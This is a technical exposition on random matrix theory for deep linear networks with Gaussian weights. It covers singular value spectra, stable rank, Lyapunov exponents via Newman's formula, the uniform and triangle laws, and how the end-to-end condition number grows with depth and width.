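At θ = 0 the first formula gives x ≈ eL, the edge found above, and the factor θ/π makes the density zero there. Far below the edge, θ approaches π and the density approaches 1/(Lx). This convergence is slow, since θ/π is roughly 1 − 1/log(L/x) when x is much smaller than L. The value of θ/π is 0.43 at x = L, 0.68 at L/10 and 0.85 at L/1000.

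Because θ stayed fixed in this calculation, it does not cover the values closest to zero. A limit that Ipsen computed fills the gap. The moments of x^(1/L) converge to those of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a density of

ρ(x) ≈ x^(1/L)/(Lx).

The extra factor x^(1/L) stays close to 1 until log(1/x) is comparable to L, so the 1/(Lx) law holds down to x exponentially small in L. Ipsen's limit does not show the upper cutoff, because (eL)^(1/L) tends to 1.

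Both corrections are still visible at a hundred layers, where the exact formulas give a density between 70 and 82 percent of 1/(Lx) from about x = 10⁻¹² to about x = 5. A density proportional to 1/x puts equal numbers of values into equal ranges of log x, so a hundred-layer network has about as many squared singular values between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Why the tail has to exist

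The weight variance keeps the mean of x at 1 at every depth while most of the values shrink toward zero, so the few that remain must be large. At a hundred layers, 89 percent of the singular values are below 0.01. Their squares are below 0.0001, so together they contribute less than 0.0001 to the mean. The squares of the other 11 percent must therefore average about 9.

As depth increases, the sum of squares becomes more concentrated in the largest singular values. With one layer, the 39 percent of singular values above 1 account for 80 percent of the sum. With ten layers, 15 percent are above 1 and account for 94 percent, and with a hundred layers, about 3 percent are above 1 and account for 99 percent.

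The mean of 1 also explains why the cutoff is proportional to L. If the density is 1/(Lx), then x times the density is 1/L, so each interval of x contributes its length divided by L to the mean. The contributions from 0 to L add up to 1, so a sharp cutoff would have to be at L. The actual density falls below 1/(Lx) well before the edge, so the tail must extend further, to eL, to give the same mean.

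### The stable rank

The stable rank of J, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, turns this concentration into a count of directions. It equals the rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same and is smaller otherwise. For a wide network the sum is close to n, so

stable rank ≈ n/x_max ≈ n/(eL).

A single Gaussian layer of width 1000 has a stable rank of 250. With ten layers it is 35.

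For a hundred layers, the sum of the squared singular values is about 1000 and the largest singular value is about 16.5, so the stable rank is about 1000/16.5², or 3.7. The ordinary rank is 1000, because the matrix is invertible with probability 1. But by the limiting density, the four largest singular values account for about 55 percent of the sum of squares, and the ten largest for about 82 percent. These figures are only a guide at this width, because the largest singular value varies noticeably from draw to draw when L/n is 0.1.

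The variance of x gives a second count of directions. Pennington and colleagues tracked the spectra of nonlinear networks during training and measured conditioning as the square of the mean of x divided by the mean of x². This ratio is 1 if all singular values are equal. For a Gaussian linear network at initialization it is 1/(L+1), and multiplying by n gives n/(L+1), about 9.9 directions in the example. This count is larger than the stable rank because it depends on the whole tail, not only on the largest value.

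The second count determines how similar the outputs for unrelated inputs become. Two random input directions in 1000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. After the hundred layers, the typical cosine between their outputs is about √((L+1)/n), or 0.32, because most of each output's length lies along the same few directions.

Quantum physics uses the same edge formula. A density matrix describes a quantum state known only statistically, and its eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1. Dividing JJᵀ by its trace gives such a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the reciprocal of the stable rank, about x_max/n. *Generating random density matrices* (2010) uses the Fuss–Catalan edge to find this eigenvalue for random states built from products of complex Gaussian matrices.

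A network's width has to grow in proportion to its depth to keep the stable rank constant. At fixed width, the formula n/(eL) eventually fails. The stable rank is always at least 1, because the sum of the squared singular values includes the largest square, but the formula falls below 1 when L exceeds n/e, or about 368 layers at width 1000. The wide-network limit becomes inaccurate well before that depth.

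## Growth rates of singular values in very deep products

If the width n stays fixed while the depth L grows without limit, the singular values of J have no limiting curve because each keeps shrinking exponentially, but their rates of shrinking converge. In the simplest case, a network of width 1, J is a product of L random numbers, so log |J| is a sum of L independent terms. By the law of large numbers, (1/L) log |J| tends to the mean of log |w| for a single weight w. For a standard normal weight this mean is −0.635, so in the long run |J| shrinks by a factor of about 0.53 per layer.

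### The multiplicative ergodic theorem

Valery Oseledets published the corresponding theorem for matrices in 1968. Suppose the layers are independent draws from one distribution, subject to a mild condition on the size of the weights that Gaussian weights meet. Then there are n fixed numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, the Lyapunov exponents, such that with probability 1

(1/L) log s_k → λ_k as L → ∞, for every k from 1 to n.

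Each singular value s_k settles to its own exponential rate, behaving roughly like e^(λ_k L). The exponents depend on the width and the weight distribution but not on the draw, so two networks that differ only in their random seed have the same n rates.

*Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices* (Forrester, 2012) states the theorem as the convergence of the whole matrix (JᵀJ)^(1/(2L)). If the exponents all differ, the input directions that J stretches by s₁, …, sₙ therefore also converge as L grows. A new layer multiplies J from the left, and once J stretches one input direction far more than the others, a single further layer can hardly change that direction. The limiting directions vary from draw to draw. For almost every input, the output has growth rate λ₁, because only inputs exactly perpendicular to the first limiting direction have a slower rate.

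The theorem gives neither the values of the exponents nor the speed of convergence. The exact values are rarely known. Apart from the case of diagonal matrices, Forrester knew of only one earlier calculation that works at every width, which Newman (1986) did for real Gaussian matrices in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*.

### A formula for Gaussian layers

The calculation uses the network's effect on volumes instead of on single vectors. J maps a k-dimensional unit cube to a box that may be slanted. The box's volume is largest when the cube's edges lie along the k input directions that J stretches most. That largest volume is s₁s₂⋯s_k, so it grows at the rate λ₁ + ⋯ + λ_k.

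Any cube fixed before the matrices are drawn also grows at this rate. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2021) shows that the cube's image has volume at least p · s₁s₂⋯s_k, where p is the volume of the cube's projection onto the span of the top k input directions. For Gaussian layers, rotational symmetry makes this span a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace at every depth. The distribution of p therefore does not depend on L, so (1/L) log p tends to zero.

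We still need to find how fast the volume of a fixed cube grows. After a few layers, the cube has become a slanted box in some k-dimensional subspace. The next layer multiplies its volume by a random factor. By rotational symmetry, this factor has the same distribution for every subspace. It is distributed like the volume of the box whose edges are the first k columns of a Gaussian matrix. The factors for different layers are independent.

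That volume can be built up one edge at a time. The first column has squared length χ²ₙ/n, where χ²_m stands for a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom. For the second column, only the part perpendicular to the first adds volume. This part lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so its squared length is χ²_(n−1)/n. The j-th column contributes χ²_(n−j+1)/n in the same way, independently of the others. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared volume by

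(χ²ₙ/n) · (χ²_(n−1)/n) ⋯ (χ²_(n−k+1)/n).

By the law of large numbers, λ₁ + ⋯ + λ_k is half the mean of the logarithm of this product. Subtracting the same statement for k − 1 leaves only the last factor:

λ_k = ½ E log(χ²_(n−k+1)/n).

The mean of the logarithm involves the digamma function ψ(z) = Γ′(z)/Γ(z), the derivative of log Γ(z), where Γ is the gamma function that extends factorials to non-integers. The moments of a chi-squared variable are

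E (χ²_m)ᵗ = 2ᵗ Γ(m/2 + t)/Γ(m/2),

and differentiating at t = 0 gives E log χ²_m = log 2 + ψ(m/2). This yields Newman's formula,

λ_k = ½ [log(2/n) + ψ((n − k + 1)/2)].

The values ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(½) = −1.964, with the rule ψ(z + 1) = ψ(z) + 1/z, are enough to compute the growth rates at any width. At width 2, the term log(2/n) is zero, so λ₁ = ½ψ(1) = −0.289 and λ₂ = ½ψ(½) = −0.982. At width 3, log(2/3) = −0.405 and ψ(3/2) = ψ(½) + 2 = 0.036, so λ₁ = ½(−0.405 + 0.036) = −0.184.

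| Width n | k | λ_k | Factor per layer, e^(λ_k) | Its square, e^(2λ_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.289 | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.982 | 0.375 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.184 | 0.832 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.491 | 0.612 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.184 | 0.306 | 0.094 |

At width 2 the exponents differ by exactly log 2, so in the long run the condition number doubles with every layer.

All the exponents are negative at every width, because ψ(z) is always less than log z. Even the largest singular value of a Gaussian network with weight variance 1/n therefore shrinks toward zero as depth grows, although the expected mean of the squared singular values stays at 1. Rare draws with huge outputs keep that mean at 1, as they did for a single input. In wide networks the top exponent is very small, about −1/(2n), so at width 1000 the largest singular value shrinks by a factor of about e every 2,000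 layers.

In *Lyapunov exponents for products of rectangular real, complex and quaternionic Ginibre matrices*, Ipsen (2018) simulated 4,000 products, each of 200 real Gaussian matrices of size 3 × 3. The distribution of (1/L) log s had peaks around the three exponents predicted by the formula, and the shape of the peaks also matched the theory.

Forrester extended the calculation to layers of the form Σ^(1/2)W, where W is Gaussian and Σ is the same positive definite matrix in every layer. This adds ½ log det Σ to the sum of the exponents. The individual exponents have a closed formula when the weights are complex, and Forrester tested it on 2 × 2 layers in which Σ^(1/2) doubles the second row. With weights of variance 1, the exact top exponent is 0.6356, and a simulation with a million layers gave 0.6341. The simulation tracked a single vector, rescaled it to length 1 after every layer, and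 averaged the logarithms of its lengths before rescaling. Without rescaling, multiplying the matrices directly would soon produce numbers outside the computer's range.

### The uniform law and the triangle law

The last column of the table has a pattern. At width 3 the values 0.69, 0.37 and 0.09 are almost evenly spaced, with gaps close to 1/3. The reason is that ψ(z) is close to log(z − ½) unless z is small. Putting this into the formula gives

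e^(2λ_k) ≈ (n − k)/n = 1 − k/n.

As k runs from 1 to n, these values fall from 1 to 0 in equal steps of 1/n. Since s_k^(2/L) tends to e^(2λ_k) as the depth grows, the n values of s_k^(2/L) spread out evenly between 0 and 1. When the width goes to infinity after the depth, their distribution becomes exactly uniform, which is called the uniform law.

The triangle law of Isopi and Newman is the same fact stated for s^(1/L). If s^(2/L) is uniform, the share of singular values with s^(1/L) below r is r², so the density of s^(1/L) is 2r for r between 0 and 1. The graph of this density is a straight line rising from 0 to 2, which forms a triangle with the horizontal axis. The share of exponents below −a is e^(−2a), so the exponents follow a negated exponential distribution with mean −½. The quarter-circle law gives the same mean for log s over one wide layer.

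The uniform law gives a simple estimate of most singular values of a deep, wide product:

s_k ≈ (1 − k/n)^(L/2).

The median should then be 2^(−L/2), which is 0.031 at ten layers and 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ at a hundred. The exact Fuss–Catalan values are 0.033 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate is much worse at the upper end, where it allows no singular values above 1. In a very wide network, the exact share above 1 is 15 percent at ten layers and 3 percent at a hundred. Raising singular values to the power 2/L makes large differences between them small. The largest singular value at a hundred layers is 16.5, for example, but 16.5^(2/100) is only 1.06. The uniform law is therefore a good approximation for the bulk of the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, but not for its extremes.

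### Width first or depth first

We get the same law if we reverse the order of limits and take the width to infinity before the depth. In Ipsen's limit for the Fuss–Catalan distribution, x^(1/L) = s^(2/L) becomes uniformly distributed as the depth grows.

Free probability gives a more general formula. Kargin (2007), in *Lyapunov Exponents of Free Operators*, repeated the volume argument at infinite width, with a fraction t = k/n of the dimensions in place of the number k. If S is the S-transform of one layer's squared singular values, the exponent at position t is

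λ(t) = −½ log S(−t).

A Gaussian layer has S(z) = 1/(1 + z), so λ(t) = ½ log(1 − t), which agrees with Newman's formula for large n. The exponents of free factors add because their S-transforms multiply, so replacing half of the Gaussian layers with orthogonal ones halves every exponent. Tucci (2008), in *Limits Laws for Geometric Means of Free Random Variables*, derived the limiting distribution of s^(1/L) directly from S and obtained the density 2r for quarter-circle layers.

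Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2014), in *Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices*, explain the triangle law through the eigenvalues of J, the complex numbers ζ for which Jv = ζv has a nonzero solution v. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of one wide Gaussian layer fill the unit disk in the complex plane evenly. A smaller disk of radius r has r² times the area, so a share r² of the eigenvalues lies within distance r of zero, as in the triangle law. As the width grows, the distribution of |ζ|^(1/L) for a product of L layers converges to that of |ζ| for one layer. As the depth grows, |ζ|^(1/L) and s^(1/L) converge to the same n numbers. Hanin and Paouris present this argument as a heuristic, because the first limit is taken at fixed depth and the second at fixed width.

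### How deep and how wide

A real network has finite depth and width, and neither order of limits shows how large they must be. Hanin and Paouris answered this for real Gaussian layers, up to constants. They measured the error of the uniform law as the largest difference, over all thresholds t, between the share of values s^(2/L) below t and the share that the uniform distribution assigns. For any small ε, the error is below ε with high probability as soon as

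L > C/ε² and n > C log(1/ε)/ε,

where C stands for constants that do not depend on L or n. For fixed ε, the probability of a larger error falls exponentially in nL. No condition ties the depth to the width, so the uniform law holds however L and n go to infinity.

Behind this theorem is a bound on sums of exponents. Write λ_k(L) for (1/L) log s_k at finite depth. The bound limits the chance that

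(1/n) |Σ (λ_i(L) − λ_i)|, summed over i from m to k,

exceeds a given size δ, provided that δ is at least a constant times (k/(nL)) log(en/k). When k is a fixed fraction of n, this proviso reduces to δ > C/L, whatever the width. For the first few exponents, the bound gives useful information once L is much larger than log n.

The two conditions on L and n correspond to separate errors in the uniform law, which are at most of order 1/√L at infinite width and (log n)/n at infinite depth. The (log n)/n rate is nearly the best possible, because the distribution of n separate values must differ from a continuous one by at least order 1/n. The 1/√L bound may be looser than necessary. In a very wide network, the share of singular values above 1, which is zero under the uniform law, falls fivefold between ten and a hundred layers, while 1/√L falls only by a factor of 3.2.

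### Weights from other distributions

Individual exponents depend on the weight distribution. At width 1, a weight drawn uniformly from −√3 to √3 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, but the exponent is −0.451 instead of −0.635. For larger n, even the top exponent can differ by order 1/n between distributions with the same variance.

These differences disappear from the overall distribution as the width grows. Isopi and Newman proved the triangle law for non-Gaussian weights with the depth going to infinity first. Hanin and Paouris conjectured that their finite-size results also extend beyond Gaussian weights, and Hanin and Jiang proved such a result for the uniform law. They assume that the weights, multiplied by √n, are independent draws from one fixed distribution with

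- mean zero and variance 1,
- a finite fourth moment, and
- a probability density that never exceeds some finite bound.

Under these assumptions, for every ε below ½, the error of the uniform law exceeds ε with probability at most

c₃ exp(−c₄ nLε²/log n), provided that L > c₁/ε² and n > c₂ log(1/ε)/ε².

The constants depend only on the fourth moment and the bound on the density. The depth condition has the same form as in the Gaussian theorem, but the width condition is stricter, with ε² in place of ε. Depth and width can again grow at any relative rate. Hanin and Jiang do not give numerical values for the constants, so the theorem cannot be used to confirm that a particular network is deep and wide enough.

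The first of the proof's two main steps replaces the largest volume over all cubes by the volume of one fixed cube, with edges along the first k coordinate directions. In the Gaussian case, rotational symmetry ensured that this cube was unlikely to be nearly perpendicular to the top k input directions of J. Without that symmetry, little is known about those directions. Hanin and Jiang therefore set the first layer W₁ aside and consider the product of all the others, which is independent of W₁. Conditional on this product, its top k input directions span a fixed subspace, while the distribution of W₁ is unchanged. It is then enough to show that W₁ rarely sends the cube to a box whose projection onto this subspace has almost no volume.

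The second step follows the fixed cube through the layers. The logarithm of its volume is a sum with one term per layer, but the terms are no longer independent, since the distribution of each can depend on the subspace that the earlier layers produced. The mean of the squared volume factor does not depend on it. For every subspace and every weight distribution with the right mean and variance, it is

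(n/n) · ((n − 1)/n) ⋯ ((n − k + 1)/n).

Hanin and Jiang show that the logarithm of the squared factor rarely differs from the logarithm of this mean by more than order log k, which is negligible after division by n. They then use a concentration inequality for dependent terms to control the sum over layers. The resulting sums of exponents are close to the sums of ½ log((n − k + 1)/n), and these values give the uniform law.

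### Why the density must be bounded

A bounded density rules out weights that take any single value with positive probability. Suppose each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability. A layer has rank one if every row equals the first row or its negative, which happens with probability 2^(−(n−1)²). Because this probability is positive, a network that keeps getting deeper eventually contains such a layer. From then on J has rank at most one, so every exponent after the first is minus infinity and the uniform law fails.

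At width 3, each layer has rank one with probability 1/16, so a hundred-layer network almost certainly contains a rank-one layer. At width 10 the probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, so such a layer would be likely only at depths far beyond any real network. At fixed depth, the problem disappears as the width goes to infinity, which is why the Fuss–Catalan limit holds for these weights too.

The proof uses the bounded density to estimate how likely a random vector is to have a very short projection onto a given subspace. If the vector's entries are independent and have bounded densities, its projection also has a bounded density, so the projection is unlikely to be very close to zero. Weights with only two possible values can give a projection of exactly zero with positive probability. Isopi and Newman noted that the triangle law requires at least a continuous weight distribution, but they did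 not know the weakest sufficient condition.

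## Why the condition number grows with depth

In the infinite-width limit, κ is infinite at every depth L, because the limiting density of singular values extends down to zero. This limit therefore cannot be used to study how κ grows. At finite width, a square Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability 1, so its smallest singular value sₙ is positive and κ is finite. How fast κ grows with depth depends mainly on how close sₙ is to zero.

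### One Gaussian layer

Alan Edelman solved the one-layer case in 1988. Finch (2015), in *Condition Numbers of Matrices*, gives the result for large n as

E log κ ≈ log n + 1.537,

so the geometric mean of κ is about 4.65n. Edelman also found the limiting distribution, which Edelman and Sutton, in *Tails of Condition Number Distributions*, use to check their own estimates:

P(κ/n > x) → 1 − exp(−2/x − 2/x²).

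Setting this to ½ gives a median κ of about 3.67n. For large x the probability is close to 2/x, so about 2 percent of draws have a κ above 100n. The tail falls off so slowly that the mean of κ is infinite, so the results here concern the median of κ or the mean of log κ.

The condition number of a full Gaussian matrix grows in proportion to n, which is mild by the standards of numerical analysis. At n = 100, it is typically about 465. Finch contrasts this with random triangular matrices that have ones on the diagonal and independent standard normal entries below it. Their condition number grows like 1.306ⁿ, which is about 4 × 10¹¹ at n = 100.

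### The smallest singular value of a product

For a product of L layers, the density near zero gives a first estimate of sₙ. Up to a factor between 0.64 and 1, the share of singular values below a small threshold ε is ε^(2/(L+1)). Only one of the n singular values should lie below ε when this share equals 1/n. Solving for ε gives

sₙ ≈ n^(−(L+1)/2),

times a constant that falls from 1.57 at one layer toward 1 at large depth. The largest singular value is about √(eL), so

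κ ≈ n^((L+1)/2) · √(eL).

Each additional layer multiplies this estimate by roughly √n.

Using a density to locate a single singular value needs justification. Kuijlaars and Zhang (2013) provided it for complex Gaussian weights in *Singular values of products of Ginibre random matrices, multiple orthogonal polynomials*, by calculating the joint statistics of the smallest singular values in the limit of large n. They used entries of variance 1, for which *Singular Values of Products of Ginibre Random Matrices* (2016) notes that the squared singular values nearest zero are spaced at distances of order 1/n, however many factors the product has. Changing the variance to 1/n divides every squared singular value by nᴸ, so the smallest ones are of order n^(−(L+1)), which agrees with the estimate from the density.

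The uniform law for very deep products suggests nearly the same growth. If the n values of s^(2/L) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest should be about 1/n, so sₙ should be about n^(−L/2). This argument is heuristic because Hanin and Jiang proved the law for the overall distribution, not for individual values.

### Bounds at any depth and width

The density estimate has the right power of n, but it omits a factor that grows exponentially with depth. An elementary argument recovers that factor. Let d be the distance from the last column of J to the space spanned by the other columns. There is a vector v with last entry 1 for which Jv has length exactly d. Since v has length at least 1, and J shrinks no vector by more than the factor sₙ,

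sₙ ≤ d.

For a bound in the other direction, take the unit vector u that J stretches least, and let q be the absolute value of its last entry. Ju is the last column times ±q, plus some combination of the other columns, so its length is at least qd. Its length is also sₙ. Therefore

qd ≤ sₙ ≤ d.

The distribution of d follows from the volume argument behind Newman's formula. The distance d is the volume of the image of the whole unit cube divided by the volume of the image of the cube's first n − 1 edges. Each layer multiplies this ratio by an independent factor |g|/√n, where g is a standard normal variable, so

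d = |g₁g₂⋯g_L| / n^(L/2).

By rotational symmetry, u points in a uniformly random direction, so q is also distributed approximately like |g|/√n. The mean of log |g| is −0.635, or −½ log 3.56. Averaging the logarithms shows that the geometric mean of sₙ lies between

(3.56n)^(−(L+1)/2) and (3.56n)^(−L/2).

These bounds do not require the depth to be small or large compared with the width. They also agree with the very deep limit, in which log κ grows per layer by

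λ₁ − λₙ = ½[ψ(n/2) − ψ(½)] ≈ ½ log(3.56n).

The density estimate and the exponents therefore both give half of log n per layer, but they differ by a factor of √3.56, about 1.9, per layer. This is because the density estimate gives a threshold with one singular value below it on average, and that value can be far below the threshold. In a very deep product, the smallest singular value shrinks relative to the second smallest by a factor of 2 per layer, so it can lie further below the threshold as depth grows.

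The growing gap also shows which of the two bounds is closer to the truth. The quantity 1/d² is a sum of n terms q_k²/s_k², where q_k is the last entry of the input direction that J stretches by s_k. Once sₙ is far below the other singular values, its term usually dominates the sum, so sₙ is close to the lower bound qd. For a deep network that is still much wider than it is deep, this gives

κ ≈ √(eL) · (3.56n)^((L+1)/2).

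At L = 1, with the exact value 2 for the largest singular value, the same reasoning gives a condition number of 7.1n instead of Edelman's 4.65n. The error should shrink as layers are added, because the smallest singular values move further apart.

Individual draws vary widely around this typical value. The logarithm of d is a sum of L independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 1.11, so its standard deviation is 1.11√L. At 11 layers, one standard deviation is a factor of about 40 in either direction. Akemann and colleagues showed that, for complex Gaussian weights at fixed width, the logarithm of each singular value becomes normally distributed as the depth grows.

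### A network of width 100

At width 100, the formulas give the following values. The last column shows what κ would be if it were the product of the layers' condition numbers.

| Depth L | Largest s | κ from the density | κ with the factor 3.56 | Product of the layers' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2,600 | 17,000 | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
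| 11 | 5.6 | 6 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 15 | 6.5 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10⁴⁰ |

A condition number of 10¹⁶ is about the limit for double-precision arithmetic. If we try to recover the input from the output at that point, rounding errors can leave no correct digits in the input's component along the direction that J stretches least.

The density estimate reaches this limit at 15 layers, and the growth rate for very deep networks, used without a prefactor, reaches it at 13. The two bounds on sₙ reach it earlier, at 11 or 12 layers in a typical draw. A network of ordinary size can therefore have an end-to-end matrix that is invertible in theory but not in floating-point arithmetic.

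Going from 10 to 11 layers raises the largest singular value by only about 5 percent but divides the smallest by about 19.

### Why the layers' condition numbers do not multiply

The inequality κ(AB) ≤ κ(A)κ(B) and Edelman's result together give an upper bound for the whole network:

E log κ(J) ≤ L(log n + 1.537).

The bound on log κ grows by log n per layer, twice the leading term of the actual growth rate. At width 100, it allows κ to reach 10¹⁶ after six layers.

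The factors d and q explain why the condition number grows more slowly than the upper bound. For one layer, sₙ is of order 1/n because d and q each contribute a factor of about 1/√n. The factor in d measures how close one column comes to the span of the others, and the factor in q arises because the least-stretched direction is spread over all n coordinates. Each added layer gives d another factor of about 1/√n, but q enters only once for the whole product, so sₙ shrinks by about 1/√n per added layer rather than 1/n. Reaching the upper bound would require the singular vectors of successive layers to align, which almost never happens with independent Gaussian layers.

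### Inputs confined to r directions

The condition number κ of J is the ratio of the most to the least that J stretches any direction in the n-dimensional input space. If the inputs lie in a fixed r-dimensional subspace chosen independently of the weights, only the r singular values of J restricted to that subspace affect the data. The ratio of the largest to the smallest of these can be much smaller than κ.

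The difference is already large for one layer. For an n-by-r Gaussian matrix, Chen and Dongarra (2008), in *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices*, prove that

E log κ < log(n/(n − r + 1)) + 2.258.

When r = n/2, this bound stays below 3 at any width. Chen and Dongarra calculate that a 10-by-5 matrix has a chance of less than 6 in 10 million of having κ above 100. For a 10-by-10 matrix, the chance is about one in six by Edelman and Sutton's tail estimate.

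The S-transform extends the calculation to L layers. Let K be the n-by-r matrix that describes the action of the first few layers on the subspace, and let Φ = KᵀK, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values so far. Given K, the next Gaussian layer replaces Φ by a matrix with the same distribution as

Φ^(1/2) GᵀG Φ^(1/2),

where G is a new n-by-r Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n. Each layer therefore multiplies the spectrum by that of an r-by-r matrix GᵀG. For large r and n, the eigenvalues of GᵀG have mean 1, variance r/n and S-transform 1/(1 + rz/n). Multiplying L of these and converting back gives

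M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)(1 + rz/n)ᴸ / z.

With r = n this is the earlier formula for square layers. Variances add across layers, so the variance of x is Lr/n.

Now let r be much smaller than n and write t = Lr/n. The factor (1 + rz/n)ᴸ tends to e^(tz), which leaves

M⁻¹(z) = (1 + 1/z) e^(tz).

Depth, width and the number of directions now enter only through t. The edges of the spectrum are at the points where the derivative of log M⁻¹ vanishes:

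t + 1/(1 + z) − 1/z = 0, or z(1 + z) = 1/t.

This quadratic has the solutions

z = (−1 ± √(1 + 4/t))/2.

The positive solution gives the upper edge, as it did for square layers. The negative one is below −1 and gives the lower edge, because M(x) starts at −1 when x = 0 and decreases until x reaches the spectrum. The two solutions add up to −1, which simplifies the ratio of the edges. With z now standing for the positive solution,

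κ = (1 + 1/z) · exp(½√(t² + 4t)).

| t = Lr/n | Smallest s | Largest s | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 2.20 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 5.46 | 4,400 |

For small t, κ is about e^(2√t), and for large t it is about e · t · e^(t/2). The growth is still exponential in depth, but the rate per layer is only about r/(2n) instead of (log n)/2. A network with r/n = 0.01 reaches t = 1 after a hundred layers, where κ is 8. At that depth, κ over all input directions is about 10¹⁸⁰ if the width is 1000.

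Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, prove a version of this limit and give the same two edges. They first send L and n to infinity at a fixed ratio with r fixed, then let r grow with Lr/n held constant. Their theorem does not cover all three growing at once. They call the limiting distribution of x free log-normal. Under it, log x is distributed like the eigenvalues of the sum of two large matrices whose eigenvectors are randomly oriented relative to each other. One matrix has eigenvalues that follow a semicircle of variance t, and the other has eigenvalues that are uniform between −t and 0.

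This description accounts for both approximations to κ. When t is small, the semicircle dominates. It extends 2√t on either side of zero, so log x covers a range of about 4√t, and log κ is half of that, or about 2√t. When t is large, the uniform part is much wider than the semicircle, so log x covers a range of roughly t and log κ grows like t/2.

The values in the table assume that the data vary equally in all r directions. If the data vary more in some directions than in others, the overall condition number can be as high as κ times the condition number of the data matrix.

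When r is a sizable fraction of n, the full formula for M⁻¹ replaces the limit in t. With c = r/n, the edges come from

Lcz² + (L − 1)cz − 1 = 0.

For ten layers and r = n/2, κ is about 700, whereas the formula in t would give about 200. Over all directions at width 100 it is about 6 × 10¹⁴, so leaving out half of the input directions removes nearly the whole problem. As the depth grows, κ increases per layer by a factor that approaches

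(1 − r/n)^(−1/2),

which is 1.05 for a tenth of the directions, 1.41 for half of them and 3.2 for nine tenths. Setting r = n − 1 gives √n, the growth found for square layers up to a constant.

The condition number stays finite in the wide limit because every layer has more dimensions than the data. Ipsen states that the spectrum of a product of rectangular matrices has a gap above zero exactly when all the other dimensions exceed the smallest one by a fixed ratio. If even one other dimension matches the smallest, the density extends down to zero. A layer narrower than r makes some of the product's singular values exactly zero, as Pérez Castillo points out for two factors.

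### Four measures of conditioning

The condition number is one measure of how unevenly J stretches its inputs. Pennington and colleagues instead use the largest singular value and the variance of x, and treat large values of either as a sign that training will be slow. The stable rank is a fourth measure. The table compares all four for matrices of width 1000, with typical values of κ. The last row is an artificial matrix with half its singular values equal to √2 and the other half zero, so that its mean squared singular value is also 1.

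| Matrix | κ | Largest s | Variance of x | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal layers, any depth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1000 |
| 1 Gaussian layer | 4,700 | 2.0 | 1 | 250 |
| 10 Gaussian layers | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 Gaussian layers | 10¹⁸⁰ | 16.5 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 10 Gaussian layers, inputs in 100 directions | 8.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 21 |
| Half √2, half zero | infinite | 1.4 | 1 | 500 |

The largest singular value and the variance describe the upper tail and barely depend on how small the smallest singular values are. A squared singular value of 10⁻⁴ contributes practically the same to the variance as one of 10⁻⁴⁰. The artificial matrix has the same variance as one Gaussian layer and a smaller largest singular value, yet it maps half of all input directions to zero. Both measures also depend on the overall scale of J, so they can be compared between networks only when the mean of x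 is fixed at 1.

For inputs confined to r directions, with r much smaller than n, the variance predicts κ much better than it does for square layers. It equals t, which determines the whole limiting spectrum, including κ. For square layers, the limiting variance cannot determine κ, because κ depends strongly on the width and the limiting variance does not.

The stable rank does not change with scale, but it depends heavily on the largest singular value and does not measure whether the remaining directions are usable. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 equal to 1 has a stable rank of only 11, although its κ is 10 and it is easy to invert. The artificial matrix has a much higher stable rank of 500 but cannot be inverted.

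The condition number κ depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. Changing one singular value of a 1000 × 1000 orthogonal matrix from 1 to 10⁻⁹ raises κ from 1 to 10⁹, though a random input loses almost none of its length. Changing half of the singular values to 10⁻⁹ gives the same κ. κ also does not depend on scale, so it is 1 for an orthogonal matrix multiplied by 10⁻⁹, even though that matrix shrinks every input by a factor of 10⁹.

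## What happens when depth and width grow together

The values given so far for κ, the largest singular value and the stable rank describe either typical draws of the weights or averages over draws. When depth is comparable to width, typical and average values can be far apart, and two networks that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, controls this effect, which appears even for a single input.

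### The length of one output

For Gaussian weights and a fixed input v of length 1, ‖Jv‖² is a product of L independent factors χ²ₙ/n, so its logarithm is a sum of L independent terms. Each term has

mean log(2/n) + ψ(n/2) ≈ −1/n and variance ψ′(n/2) ≈ 2/n.

By the central limit theorem, log ‖Jv‖² is close to normal in a deep network, with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. Both depend only on the ratio of depth to width, so 50 layers of width 500 give nearly the same distribution as 500 layers of width 5,000.

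If the logarithm of a variable is normal, the variable's mean is e raised to the logarithm's mean plus half the logarithm's variance. Here the mean is e⁰ = 1, which agrees with the variance rule. The median is e^(−L/n), which shrinks as the number of layers grows. Weighting each draw by ‖Jv‖² shifts the normal distribution of the logarithm up by 2L/n, so half of the mean comes from draws in which ‖Jv‖² exceeds e^(L/n).

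| L/n | Median of ‖Jv‖² | Draws with ‖Jv‖² above 1 | Largest draws that supply half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 41% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 24% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.3% | 0.0004% |

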